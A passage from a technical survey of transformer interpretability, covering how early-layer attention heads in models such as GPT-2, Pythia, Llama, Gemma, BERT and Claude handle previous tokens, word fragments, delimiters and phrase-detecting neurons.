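| 6 | 0.79 | average over about fifty tokens |
| 0 | 0.73 | average over about fifty tokens |
| 4 | 0.69 | last five tokens |
| 3 | 0.63 | last five tokens |
| 10 | 0.62 | average over about fifty tokens, some duplicates |
| 2 | 0.55 | average over about fifty tokens |
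| 8 | 0.44 | average over about fifty tokens |
| 1 | 0.40 | nearby duplicates |
| 9 | 0.40 | average over about fifty tokens |
| 5 | 0.29 | duplicates at almost any distance |

Both methods identify heads 1 and 5 as duplicate heads and favour head 7 for joining tokens. Their results differ for heads 6 and 11, which have better AUROCs than heads 3 and 4.

For head 6, the likely reason is that the AUROC ignores distance. If the head's kernel decays with a constant of fifty tokens, a token thirty places back has a positional factor of $e^{-29/50} \approx 0.56$ relative to the previous token. With a decay constant of five, the factor would be about 0.003. Head 6 may therefore attend from "chloride" to "sodium" whether "sodium" is the previous word or in an earlier sentence. Words that form phrases also tend to appear in the same passages, so an affinity between them helps the head track the topic.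 Gibson observed that head 6 puts more weight on keywords than on function words, which fits this reading.

A head could also get a good AUROC just by favouring common tokens, because common tokens come before almost everything. That seems an unlikely explanation for head 6, which emphasises keywords. Head 8 emphasises function words but scores only 0.44. The comparison is loose, since Gibson mostly examined these heads with "the" as the current token and his content factor includes more than affinity.

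The averages also hide specialisation. Head 4 gives excellent results for "iens" and "tarian" but has a middling AUROC over the whole vocabulary. A head that joined word fragments well but ignored pairs of whole words would produce the same pattern. Head 11 could be a detokenization head that Gibson's classification missed, but ranking predecessors well doesn't show that the head attends to adjacent tokens.

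The six averaging heads contribute little to phrase features because their output contains almost no record of the order of recent tokens. With a decay constant of fifty, the previous token gets about 1.94% of the attention before accounting for content, and the token before it gets 1.90%. Gibson treats the combined output of these heads as a "bag of tokens", a weighted average of one vector per recent token. From the weights, he found roughly a hundred neurons in the first MLP that respond strongly to this average. One of them separates British from American usage: "favour", "BBC" and "London" raise its activation, and "color" and "Texas" lower it. Much of what layer 0 copies therefore describes the surrounding text, and only a minority of its heads are plausible sources for two-word features.

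Kamoda and colleagues acknowledge three limits to their analysis. It covers only layer 0, although detokenization continues in later layers. It also depends on features of GPT-2 that newer models lack, since Llama 3 and Gemma 2 have no bias terms in these matrices and don't add position vectors to the embeddings. Finally, it can't explain how a head stops attending to nearby tokens when a word is already a single token, as it should because there is nothing to join. They leave finding this mechanism in the weights to future work.

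### How affinity affects the phrase question

Token affinity is one way a head's attention weight can vary with the pair of tokens. The four city names, which a pure sum cannot separate, illustrate this.

Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.8 on the first token in "San Diego" and "Los Angeles", but only 0.3 in "San Angeles" and "Los Diego", because the affinities are lower there. (These numbers are invented.) The rest of the attention goes to a default token that contributes nothing. Write $u_{\text{San}}$ and $u_{\text{Los}}$ for the vectors that the head copies at full weight. The interaction contrast of the head's output is then

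$$0.8\,u_{\text{San}} - 0.3\,u_{\text{Los}} - 0.3\,u_{\text{San}} + 0.8\,u_{\text{Los}} = 0.5\,(u_{\text{San}} + u_{\text{Los}}).$$

A probe that reads both vectors as 1 scores the real cities at 0.8 and the crossed ones at 0.3, so it separates them before any MLP has acted.

However, the pair changes only the length of the copied vector. "San Diego" and "San Francisco" both produce a long $u_{\text{San}}$, and if the attention weights are equal, the head writes the same vector for both cities. The head's output can indicate that the current token fits well with "San", but a later component has to combine this output with the embedding of "Diego" or "Francisco" to identify the city. This would be easier for an MLP than starting from a pure sum, since a mismatched pair would already have a weaker signal.

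The affinities in GPT-2 suggest an effect of this kind but don't show how large it is. Head 7's affinities range from −35 to 31 in a sample of the vocabulary. After division by 8, the extremes differ by a factor of $e^{8.25}$, or almost 4,000, in unnormalised attention. Ordinary pairs will differ by far less, and the final weight also depends on every competing token in the text.

### The sharpest previous-token heads come later

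The clear previous-token heads in GPT-2 small are in layers 2 to 4, and no layer-0 head is as strong as the best of them. Head 3 of layer 3 gives the previous token an average attention weight of roughly 0.67, and head 11 of layer 4 gives it about 0.99. By a loose criterion, which requires only that a head's average attention be highest at distance one, 69 of the model's 144 heads qualify as previous-token heads.

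GPT-2's position vectors lie along a helix, but the main previous-token heads in layers 2 to 4 don't find the previous token by looking up the preceding point on it. That method would fail if neighbouring positions shared the same vector, yet averaging the position vectors in groups of ten leaves these heads' attention patterns nearly the same and changes the model's output very little. The averaging does seem to matter for heads 4 and 7 in layer 0, which are two of Gibson's three detokenization heads.

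Later heads also get information about token order from early heads. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so an early head that spreads its attention over all of them produces a different result at each position. Early heads write these results into the residual stream, where they form a second helix, distinct from the original position vectors. This helix is easiest to see in a text that repeats one word a thousand times, because then the vectors can differ only by position.

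Head 2 of layer 2 attends to the previous token by combining two tendencies. Its scores are higher for more recent positions and lower for tokens that match the current one. Suppose the score, after scaling, drops by 1 for each step back and by a further 4 for a match. The current token then scores −4, the previous token −1, the one before it −2, and so on. The softmax gives the previous token about 0.61, the one before it 0.23 and the current token only 0.03.

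The method can fail when the previous token is identical to the current one. The penalty then applies to the previous token too, giving it a score of −5, and most of the attention moves to the token two back. GPT-2's previous-token heads do work less well on consecutive identical tokens.

Head 11 of layer 4 has a high score specifically at distance one, rather than relying on a low score for the current token. It appears to collect the rougher signals left by six heads in layers 1 to 3. Blurring the positional information in the stream just before layer 2 removes the pattern of head 2 in that layer, but similar blurring just before layer 4 does little damage to head 11.

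This order limits what a sharp previous-token head can do for early phrase features in GPT-2. The MLP in layer 0 can receive the previous token only through the less precise layer-0 heads. By layer 4, four MLPs have already acted, and the vector at "social" contains information from earlier words as well as the token itself. The head at layer 4 therefore copies a partly processed context. Redirecting this head's attention and doubling its output can also change which word GPT-2 repeats from earlier in a text, which suggests that the copying mechanism in later layers uses the head's output.

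### Previous-token heads with rotary encoding

A model with rotary encoding can have a sharp previous-token head in its first layer. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* proves that a single head can put nearly all its attention on the previous token, for any chosen precision and text length. The construction uses the same vector for every key and rotates each query back by one position, so that a query and key line up exactly when they are one position apart.

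If the head used only the fastest pair of dimensions, distance seven would match almost as well as distance one, so the head would have to multiply the alignment by about 125 to create a five-unit gap between them.

The paper also proves that a head with no positional encoding can't act as a previous-token head. In a text that repeats one token, all the keys are identical, so the head must give every position the same weight.

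In Gemma 7B, the learned heads closely resemble the construction. The paper measured the length of the query and key vectors at each rotary frequency, averaged over ten Shakespeare quotations, and heads 5 and 8 of the first layer stood out for using the highest frequencies. Head 8 is the previous-token head. Head 5 attends to the current token, which seems pointless because the residual stream already contains that token. The paper suggests this may be a training "bug". Results for Llama 3.1 8B were consistent with those for Gemma.

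Another Gemma head combines position with content. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, as it does from the "m" in "I'm", and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text. The high frequencies contribute the distance, while a low-frequency band may, according to the paper, direct attention to the default token. The rule depends only on the previous token's identity, so it doesn't test for a specific pair of tokens, but it shows that one head can switch between the previous token and a default.

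### Heads that join the pieces of a word

When a word is split into three or four tokens, a previous-token head at the last token attends only to the one before it. Other heads attend to the tokens of a word as a group.

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, looked for such heads in Llama 2-7B, using 1,000 sentences of web text. They defined a head's function by what it contributes to the residual stream, not by its attention weights. If a vector $y$ is a sum of parts $z_1, z_2, \dots$, the importance of a part is its share of the total closeness to $y$, where

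$$\text{closeness}(z_i, y) = \max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_i - y\rVert_1,\; 0\big),$$

and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up absolute values. For $y = (3,1)$ with parts $(3,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the closeness values are 3 and 1, so the parts have importances of 0.75 and 0.25.

A head counts as a previous-token head if more than half of its influence comes from the previous token in at least 70% of cases. Llama 2-7B has several, and almost all of them are by far the most important heads in their layers.

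A subword-merging head must meet two conditions, each in at least 70% of cases. More than half of the head's influence on later pieces of a word must come from earlier pieces of the same word, and its total influence on the first piece of a word must be no more than 0.005%. The definition excludes previous-token heads. Ferrando and Voita found subword-merging heads in the lower layers, where they are also among the most important heads.

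The second condition amounts to the switch that the weight analysis of GPT-2 couldn't explain. Llama's tokenizer may make such a switch easy to learn because it marks tokens that begin a word, so the current token alone could determine whether the head writes anything. That would work for the fragments of "sapiens" but not for "social security", because "security" begins a new word. A subword-merging head in this sense therefore can't join a two-word phrase.

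*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) describes a related kind of head in Pythia, called a subjoiner. The study compared sixteen-token sequences whose last four tokens formed a single word with sequences whose last four did not. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, at the end of a four-token word, head 5 of layer 2 attended most to the word's first token and less to each later one. The comparison sequences lacked this pattern.

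A fixed preference for some distance can't explain that result, because the head's attention follows the word. The head is in layer 2, where the residual stream already contains the output of two attention and MLP layers, so it may be using word boundaries that earlier components computed. Lad and colleagues regard the head as only one of many mechanisms that bring in local context.

Their broader survey covered models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft Phi families, up to 6.9 billion parameters. In each, the share of attention going to the previous five tokens was higher in early layers than in later ones. This is consistent with early layers gathering local context, but an average over heads and tokens is a coarse measure. When later heads put more attention on a default token at the start of the text, the local share falls even if the rest of their attention is just as local.

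### Cutting off the earlier text

If early layers deal mainly with nearby tokens, removing distant tokens should hardly affect those layers' outputs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this on arbitrary passages from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. At each layer, they compared a token's residual stream vector in its full context with the vector when the context was cut to the last five or ten tokens.

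The comparison used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Residual vectors tend to share a large common component, which would make any two seem similar, so the team first subtracted the average vector over all tokens.

With five tokens of context, the similarity was much higher in early layers than in later ones. It fell gradually from layer 0 to about layer 10, levelled off, and rose again in the final layer. But it was below 1 even in the early layers, and with ten tokens it was still usually not near 1. The team calls this a "soft specialisation" in nearby tokens.

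A less interesting explanation is that the early vector is mostly the current token's embedding, which truncation can't change. The team tested this by cutting the context down to the current token and a start marker. Keeping five tokens gave a much higher similarity than keeping only one, even just after layer 0, so the neighbouring tokens do affect the vector at that point.

The result depends on the kind of token. With ten tokens of context, tokens made of letters had extremely high similarity after layer 0, except for a short list of common words. Those words, such as "of" and "the", scored notably lower, and full stops, commas and newlines scored lower still. Google DeepMind's team guesses that a word fragment isn't much use until the model has joined it to its neighbours, while "the" needs no joining and can start to take in distant context at once. The team also suggests that commas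 may store a summary of the preceding clause, and that some early full stops and newlines serve as default targets for attention, a role that truncation can disturb.

Averaging heads like those in GPT-2 small would also keep the similarity below 1. If such a head has a decay constant of fifty tokens, only about 10% of its positional weight falls on the last five tokens and 18% on the last ten, so truncation replaces most of what the head averages.

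For phrase features, the test shows where the information in an early vector comes from, but not how the vector represents it. Truncation would preserve the vector at "security" equally well whether the vector encoded "social" and "security" separately or as one joint feature.

### What attention patterns leave out

Attention patterns, the six-term decomposition and the positional kernel describe only the QK half of a head. A head can attend from "iens" to "sap" every time and still write a vector that no MLP uses.

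Much of what determines whether a model can rebuild a split word can lie outside the attention pattern. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) took words that Llama 2-7B's tokenizer treats as single tokens and split them in two. A split succeeds if the model's late vector at the second piece closely resembles its vector for the intact word. "Fo" plus "lder" succeeds, while "fo" plus "od" largely fails. In 6,254 such pairs with a shared first piece, the layer 1 attention outputs at the second piece had an average cosine similarity of 0.95. These outputs are so similar that they give almost no indication of which word the model will rebuild.

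For pairs that share the second piece instead, such as "po" plus "or" and "err" plus "or", Busigin and Pinter transferred parts of the attention computation from one run to the other. Transferring the value vectors at the first piece accounted for almost all of the effect of layer 1's attention. Transferring the attention pattern made a negligible difference because the heads already attended to the first piece.

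## Heads that attend to punctuation, newlines and other delimiters

A head that attends to a comma or a line break appears in an attention plot as a vertical stripe, because many later positions attend to the same token. Three behaviours produce this stripe. In *position marking*, the head uses the delimiter to track the current token's position in its phrase or line. In *summary reading*, the head reads information about the preceding text that earlier components have collected at the delimiter. In *parking*, the head attends to the delimiter because no other token is relevant, and copies almost nothing.

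A layer-0 head can't read a summary of earlier text from a delimiter, because no component has written one yet. For early phrase features, the practical difficulty is telling whether a head uses the delimiter to mark position or attends to it by default, with little effect on the head's output.

### What copying a delimiter can create

In "Sadly, the talks failed", a previous-token head at "the" copies the comma. If the head writes this information into separate directions, a linear probe can read "first word after a comma" from the residual stream before any MLP has acted, because that feature depends only on the previous token. The feature "*but* right after a comma" depends on both the previous and current tokens, so a plain sum of their vectors represents it no better than it represents the bigram "social security".

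If a local-context head gives a weight of 0.5 to the previous token and 0.2 to the one before it, it copies a strong comma signal to the first word after a comma and a weaker one to the second. The strength of the signal therefore roughly indicates the distance from the comma, but the signal soon fades.

Computing "distance since the line break" requires attention over a longer range. A head that put 0.9 of its attention on the latest newline, however far back, would write nearly the same vector at every position in the line. A head can record distance if its weight on the newline falls as the line gets longer. In GPT-2, a head can also copy the newline's position vector $p_j$ into a stream that already contains $p_t$. The distance $t-j$ is a sum of one term for each position, so a linear probe could read it if each position is itself linearly readable. With rotary encoding, a layer-0 head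 has no position vectors to copy and must rely on the attention weights.

### Counting characters since the last newline

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of position marking in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They removed the newlines from a collection of prose and put them back at word boundaries, for widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability. To do this, it needs a count of the characters since the last newline, although tokens don't include their lengths.

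Five heads in layer 0 produce most of the early estimate of the character count. Their summed outputs predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. One of the five is a previous-token head. The other four attend to the last newline for the first few tokens of the line and then shift to the most recent tokens, each at a different point in the line.

Head 1 attends to the newline for about four tokens, and while it does, it writes towards the directions for 5 to 20 characters and away from those for 30 to 80. Once it has stopped attending to the newline, it writes towards a default count of about 40, which corresponds to eight tokens of five characters each. It adjusts this default down if the tokens it attends to are short and up if they are long. While its attention is moving off the newline, its output mixes the two estimates.

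A simplified construction in the same study shows how one head can count characters. The newline starts with all the attention, and each later token takes a fixed share α of the total from it. The newline contributes the zero vector, while every other token contributes a vector in one shared direction, with length proportional to its character count. With α = 0.05, six tokens totalling 27 characters leave the newline with a weight of 0.70 and give an output of 0.05 × 27 = 1.35. Ten tokens totalling 45 characters give 2.25. The output is proportional to the total character count until the newline has no attention left, which happens here after 20 tokens. Several heads with staggered shifts can cover longer lines.

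A linear regression on the residual stream after layer 1 recovers the count with an R² of 0.985, although the average vectors for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Most of the curve fits into six dimensions. On a straight line, 150 distinguishable counts would require very long vectors at the far end, and normalization would squeeze them together again. Each layer-0 head writes close to a straight ray, and the sum of these rays forms the curve. Layer-1 heads use this first estimate to make the count more precise.

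Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the curve. Deleting its subspace in an early layer strongly affected predictions only where the next token was a newline. In one prompt, where the last line had reached 42 characters, swapping in the average vector for a different character count changed whether the model predicted a line break.

The 2026 version of *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* adds that attention outputs affect the count representation four times as much as MLP outputs do, so the count is a good example of a feature that early attention can build mostly by itself. But a character count is easier to build than a bigram feature because it is a sum over tokens. The head has to give the right tokens weight, but it doesn't need a term specific to a pair such as "social" and "security". Precision is also limited, since probes for the individual counts have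 a typical error of 5 characters, about one token.

A test with misleading delimiters links the attention patterns to the model's behaviour. In records of code changes, the string "@@" marks a place where counting may need to restart, and some of the counting heads attend to it as they would to a newline. When Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues inserted "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the line length, these heads still attended to it, and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. They then tried 180 two-character strings at the same positions. Most lowered the probability of a newline only moderately from its original 0.79. The few strings with large effects mostly resembled code or delimiters, and strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to lower the probability more.

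Outside researchers can't repeat the analysis on Claude because its weights aren't public. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applied the line-wrapping setup to open models and found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts newlines. It also found features that, much like those in Claude, respond most strongly around a particular position in the line. T-Tech adds that automatically generated descriptions of these features often miss their role in counting.

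### Information stored at newlines and commas

Claude also represents the width of a finished line at the newline that ends it. Certain later heads, which Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues call boundary heads, compare that width with the current character count. The model represents each quantity along a curve, and the heads' QK circuit rotates one curve relative to the other so that they match best when the count is slightly below the width. As a result, the head attends strongly to the newline when the current line is almost full. Several such heads work at different offsets, and the features they activate appear about a third of the way through the model. An attention plot would show a stripe on the newline for both the boundary heads and the counting heads of layer 0, even though the boundary heads can only make their comparison after the characters have been counted.

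In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) also found that several heads in Pythia-2.8b attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties" and less to the words themselves. They gave the model short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, followed by an invitation and a sentence such as "John feels very", and measured the difference between its scores for "excited" and "nervous".

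Tigges and colleagues compared the commas with the words before them by replacing the heads' value vectors with those from a story with the preferences reversed. They held the attention patterns fixed so that the model could not stop attending to the altered commas. Replacing the vectors for the whole phrase reduced the score difference by 75%, compared with 38% for only the words before the comma and 37% for only the commas. So the commas carried about as much usable information about the person's mood as the words did.

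The stored summary matters more when the text is longer. One experiment used a version with full stops, inserted irrelevant sentences after each preference, and compared the effects of altering the full stops and altering the phrases before them.

| Irrelevant tokens after the preference | Effect of full stops relative to phrases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

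Tigges and colleagues then tested real film reviews that contained commas and that the model classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction at every token cut accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at commas cut accuracy to 82%, nearly half the drop. The commas account for only about a quarter of the effect on the score difference, which fell by 71% with removal at every token and by 18% with removal only at commas. Removing random directions had an effect of under 1%.

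The heads they identified as reading the commas are in layers 12 to 20 of a 32-layer model. They mostly did not trace the heads that write the comma summary, so the experiment doesn't show where the collecting begins. In GPT-2 small, a related circuit collects sentiment at the second occurrence of "movie" in a review, with the strongest contributions coming from two heads in layer 7. Google DeepMind's truncation test is consistent with this account, though parking could also explain its result.

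### When punctuation is necessary or sufficient

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a prompt's content its punctuation can carry. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on small logic puzzles. A typical puzzle is "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", and the possible answers are true, false and unknown. After fine-tuning, the models answered 93% to 96% of held-out puzzles correctly.

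For each layer, they set the residual stream to zero at the full stops and the question mark. If accuracy collapsed, punctuation was *necessary* at that layer. They also tested whether punctuation was *sufficient*, meaning that accuracy stayed high when they zeroed the residual stream at all the remaining tokens instead.

In GPT-2, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of the twelve layers. It was sufficient in layers 7 to 11, where the model could still answer from the punctuation vectors alone. In DeepSeek, punctuation was sufficient in the first and last layers but necessary only in the first. In Gemma, it was sufficient in layers 12, 15 and 17, but not necessary in any of those layers.

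Part of the GPT-2 result may reflect where the model gives its answer. The puzzles end in a question mark, and a GPT-style model normally produces its answer from the last token. Zeroing that token in a late layer destroys the answer regardless of where the model did the reasoning. The separate results for question marks and full stops support this reading, since the question mark alone was necessary and sufficient in the last five layers. Full stops were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4.

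Chauhan and colleagues' second experiment gives better evidence of summaries. They replaced the vector at the first full stop with one from another puzzle, such as replacing the one after "Dave is nice" with the one after "Ben is purple", and then asked "Is Ben purple?" GPT-2 was most likely to answer according to the imported sentence when they made the swap at layer 4. In DeepSeek, the rate of such answers jumped from about 20% to about 60% at layer 4 and then dropped back. The swap had little effect in Gemma. In GPT-2, swapping the words of the first sentence had mostly lost its effect by layer 4. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the first four layers transfer the sentence's content to its full stop.

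That would mean the model collects summaries partly in its early layers. But the swaps replace a layer's whole output, so they can't identify the heads responsible or separate the effect of attention from that of the MLPs. Zeroing a whole vector also creates inputs unlike any in training, which may explain an odd result at layer 4 of GPT-2, where the question mark alone was enough for a good answer but zeroing only the full stops led to poor ones. Chauhan and colleagues think the other tokens "dilute" the question mark, and accuracy did fall steadily as they restored more of those tokens.

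Only the result for DeepSeek's first layer seems to concern layer 0 directly. Taken literally, it means that punctuation holds enough information to solve the puzzle after a single layer. That would be remarkable, but it is hard to assess because the study analysed full stops and question marks separately only in GPT-2. The differences between models are also hard to explain. Chauhan and colleagues mention context length and Gemma's training by distillation, but the models also differ in size, and only GPT-2 had all its weights retrained on the puzzles.

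Larger and newer models can still benefit from extra delimiters. In *Think in Sentences*, Liu, Li and Xu (2026) gave models worked examples with an artificial marker after every sentence, which led the models to put the same marker after their own sentences. This raised Qwen2-7B's score on a reading-comprehension test by 12.5 percentage points and that of the much larger DeepSeek-V3 by 4. Two of the sixteen comparisons showed slight losses. Replacing the marker with ordinary full stops or newlines gave mixed results. The gains are compatible with models storing summaries at the markers, but they don't show which heads are involved.

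### BERT and the parking hypothesis

The idea of parking comes from earlier work on BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words and can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Its input begins with a special marker and has a separator after each passage. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) measured the attention of all 144 heads in the base model on 1,000 pieces of Wikipedia text.

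Four heads gave more than half of their attention to the previous token on average, and five others gave more than half to the next token. The previous-token heads were in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8 by the paper's numbering. Some heads in the lower layers spread their attention broadly, with at most about 10% on any one word, much like the averaging heads in layer 0 of GPT-2.

In layers 6 to 10, the two separators received over half of the attention, compared with about 1/64 if it had been spread evenly over all 128 tokens. Early heads tended to favour the start marker, while heads in the last layers favoured full stops and commas.

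Clark and colleagues concluded that the separator works as a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing. A head's attention weights always add up to one, so its attention has to go somewhere. They doubted that the separators held summaries for two reasons. First, a token that collects a summary should attend widely, but at the separators the heads gave over 90% of their attention to the separators themselves. Second, some heads used the separator only when their usual relation was absent. In one head, objects of verbs attended to their verbs with 87% accuracy, while words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator.

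They supported this with gradients, which measure how much a small change in each attention weight would affect the model's error. From layer 5 on, where attention to the separator becomes high, these gradients became very small. If $v_j = x_j W_{OV}$ is the vector that the head copies from position $j$, and $g$ is the gradient of the error with respect to the head's output, then the gradient with respect to the weight $a_{t,j}$ is $g \cdot v_j$. It is small if the copied vector is short or points in a direction that has little effect on the rest of the model.

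### Why the copied vector needs checking

Elhage and colleagues weighted their attention plots by vector length because a head can attend to a token but take little from it. The length of position $j$'s contribution is

$$a_{t,j}\,\lVert x_j W_{OV}\rVert .$$

If a comma has a weight of 0.9 and a copied vector of length 0.1, it contributes 0.09. A word with a weight of 0.05 and a vector of length 4 contributes 0.20, more than twice as much, but a plot of the weights would show almost nothing except the comma.

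Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, used a different correction. They split the attention matrix into two parts, $A = A^{\parallel} + A^{\perp}$, where $A^{\parallel}V = 0$ and $V$ is the matrix of value vectors for all positions. The first part has no effect on the head's output, and the second is the *effective attention*.

For example, let the values be single numbers: 0 for a comma, 2 for "social" and 1 for "the". Attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give an output of 0.3. The effective weights are 0, 0.12 and 0.06, which give the same output. But the effective weights don't add up to one, and they differ for "social" and "the" even though the head attended to both equally. In larger cases, effective weights can be negative.

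Sun and Marasović compared the two kinds of attention in BERT on five language tasks. The share of attention maps dominated by vertical stripes fell in all five, from 28% to 5% in a question-answering task but only from 18% to 15% in a sentiment task. In the last layer, separators and punctuation generally became less prominent, while the start marker kept its weight. They report that Kobayashi and colleagues, who measured the lengths of the weighted vectors in 2020, also found small contributions from separators and punctuation, but found small contributions from the start marker too.

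For short phrases, the length of the copied vector is a more useful check than effective attention. Effective attention removes some of the ordinary attention only when some combination of value vectors cancels out, which is guaranteed only if the text has more tokens than the head has dimensions (64 in BERT). A ten-token prompt usually has no such combination, so effective attention equals ordinary attention even if the comma's vector is tiny.

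A length check can also mislead. A long vector that is the same in every context only adds a constant, which later layers can absorb, so the part that varies between contexts is more informative. Conversely, the newline in the simplified counting head contributes exactly zero, so both the length check and the gradient would classify it as parked. But removing the newline would change the output, because it determines how much attention is left for the words. To rule out position marking, a researcher also has to remove or move the delimiter and see whether the head's output changes.

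Attending to a default token, such as a delimiter, can itself be part of phrase detection. If a head attended to the previous token only in known phrases and to the default token otherwise, its output would signal a match most clearly if it copied almost nothing from the default token.

### Delimiters and short phrases in layer 0

The counting heads in Claude are the only clear case where researchers have traced how layer-0 attention to a delimiter creates a feature, and that feature concerns the layout of the line. The heads that attend to commas in Pythia, the sentiment heads in GPT-2 and most of the separator attention in BERT are in middle or late layers. The interventions on full stops include the first layers of GPT-2 but don't isolate a head.

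None of these studies tested whether a layer-0 head creates a feature such as "first word after a comma". Given the algebra, the feature is likely to exist wherever an early head attends to the previous token and copies a vector of reasonable length from it. A probe would probably find it, but that would not show that a later component uses it.

The idea that delimiters help a model avoid detecting false phrases is also only a conjecture. In "social, security and health", a head that averages over the last few tokens still copies some information about "social" to "security". Information copied from the comma could keep a neuron that detects "social security" from firing. A test of this would need to replace the comma with another token rather than delete it, because deleting it would also move "social" one position closer to "security".

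## Evidence from probes, neurons and learned dictionary features

Pythia's layer 1 has neurons that detect two-word phrases, and its MLP is the first to receive tokens that attention heads have copied. These neurons confirm that layer-0 attention supplies the information needed to detect phrases. They are weaker evidence about what the residual stream contained before the layer-1 MLP, because the probes that found them read the neurons' outputs.

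### Twenty-one compound words

Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes to search for phrase neurons in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A sparse probe is a linear classifier that uses at most k neurons, so with k = 1 it amounts to a threshold on one neuron.

The researchers started with the thousand most frequent alphabetical bigrams in a test portion of the Pile. They dropped every pair in which either word predicted the other with a probability of 0.3 or more, which would exclude a pair like "Los Angeles". They then chose by hand 21 of the remaining pairs whose meaning is quite different from that of their separate words, such as "social security", "prime factors", "credit card" and "magnetic field".

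The dataset for each phrase had 2,000 positive examples, which were 24-token passages ending in that phrase. The negative examples were 4,000 passages ending in the first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 ending in the second word preceded by a different word. The probe's input was the neuron activations at the last token.

Gurnee and colleagues scored the probes by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it detects). A neuron that detected only the second word would fire on all 2,000 phrases but also on 4,000 negatives, giving it a precision of 1/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.5. They found many single neurons that scored far higher, separating their phrase from the negatives almost perfectly.

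They also tested whether single neurons are more predictive than arbitrary directions in the space of neuron activations. The 50 best neurons in a layer were more predictive than the 50 best of a set of random combinations of neurons. Usually one to five neurons stood out for a phrase, followed by a long tail of weaker ones.

### What else the neurons fire on

On ordinary text, these neurons respond to many unrelated n-grams. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest Pythia model fires on "factors" in "prime factors" and also on "International Coven". When Gurnee and colleagues searched ten billion tokens for its strongest activations, 16 of the top 20 were on the "he" of German words that begin with "Schönhe". A researcher who saw only those 20 examples would not guess that the neuron also responds to "prime factors".

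A neuron can score well on a probing dataset for a phrase even if most of its activations in ordinary text are on something else, because the phrase is much rarer in ordinary text than in the dataset. Suppose a phrase makes up one token in 100,000, and a neuron fires on 95% of its occurrences and on 0.1% of all other tokens. The neuron would score very well on the probing dataset, but about 99% of its activations in ordinary text would be on other tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found a milder case in a neuron for research paper titles, which had an F1 above 0.95 even though titles accounted for less than half of its activations.

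Several such neurons together can still identify a phrase. Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons from one layer of Pythia 1B that all respond to "social security" and mostly not to phrases with only one of the two words. Each neuron responds more strongly to some unrelated inputs than to "social security", but those inputs differ from neuron to neuron. For example, if "social security" gives activations of 2, 2 and 2, and an unrelated phrase gives 5, 0 and 0 (invented numbers), "social security" has the larger sum, 6 versus 5. In the real model, the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed.

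The weights offer some independent support. In all seven models, Gurnee and colleagues found the combination of large input weights and strongly negative biases that their circle construction predicts, mainly in the early layers. The largest model also used about as many neurons per compound word as the smallest.

### Where layer-1 neurons get the first word

Each Pythia layer runs its attention heads and MLP in parallel, so the layer-1 MLP reads the residual stream as layer 0 left it and receives nothing from the heads in its own layer. The layer-0 MLP acts on each token separately. We can therefore conclude without any intervention that information about "prime" can reach neuron 111 at "factors" only through the layer-0 heads. The argument is weaker for neurons in layers 2 and 3, since heads after layer 0 could also have carried information about the first word.

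Finding a neuron that detects an n-gram doesn't identify the head that supplies information about the previous token, or even the type of head. To explain why n-grams are easy to detect, Gurnee and colleagues say that a "social security" neuron need only combine the output of a previous-token head with the embedding of "security", but they didn't trace this connection in the weights. A local-context head that gives most of its attention to the previous token could serve almost as well.

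The neurons also provide indirect evidence about the stream before the MLP. A neuron's input is a linear function of the normalized stream, and GELU preserves the order of positive inputs. If a threshold on one neuron's positive output separates "prime factors" from the half-matches, a linear probe with that neuron's input weights would also separate them in the normalized stream. By the weak standard, layer-0 copying therefore already makes at least some of these phrases readable, as the algebra of sums allows for any single pair.

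The MLP pushes the half-matches towards zero, so a later component can add up several neurons without also adding up many partial signals. Gurnee and colleagues trained their probes on MLP neurons, so we don't know how much the MLP improves on the residual stream for the 21 compound words. A matching probe on the stream after layer 0 would allow the comparison.

### The copied token becomes unreadable

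Probes on the residual stream of Llama models show that information about the previous token appears and then fades across layers. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict tokens near the current one. They trained a separate probe for each layer and each offset, from three tokens back to one token ahead, using 428,000 random tokens from the Pile.

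Feucht and colleagues then tested the probes on the subjects of factual prompts that the model completed correctly. At the last token of a subject, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy on both the current and preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers. Other tokens, including earlier tokens of the same subject, didn't show this drop. They call the effect erasure and also found it in named entities from Wikipedia and at the ends of about 80,000 multi-token words, such as "intermittent".

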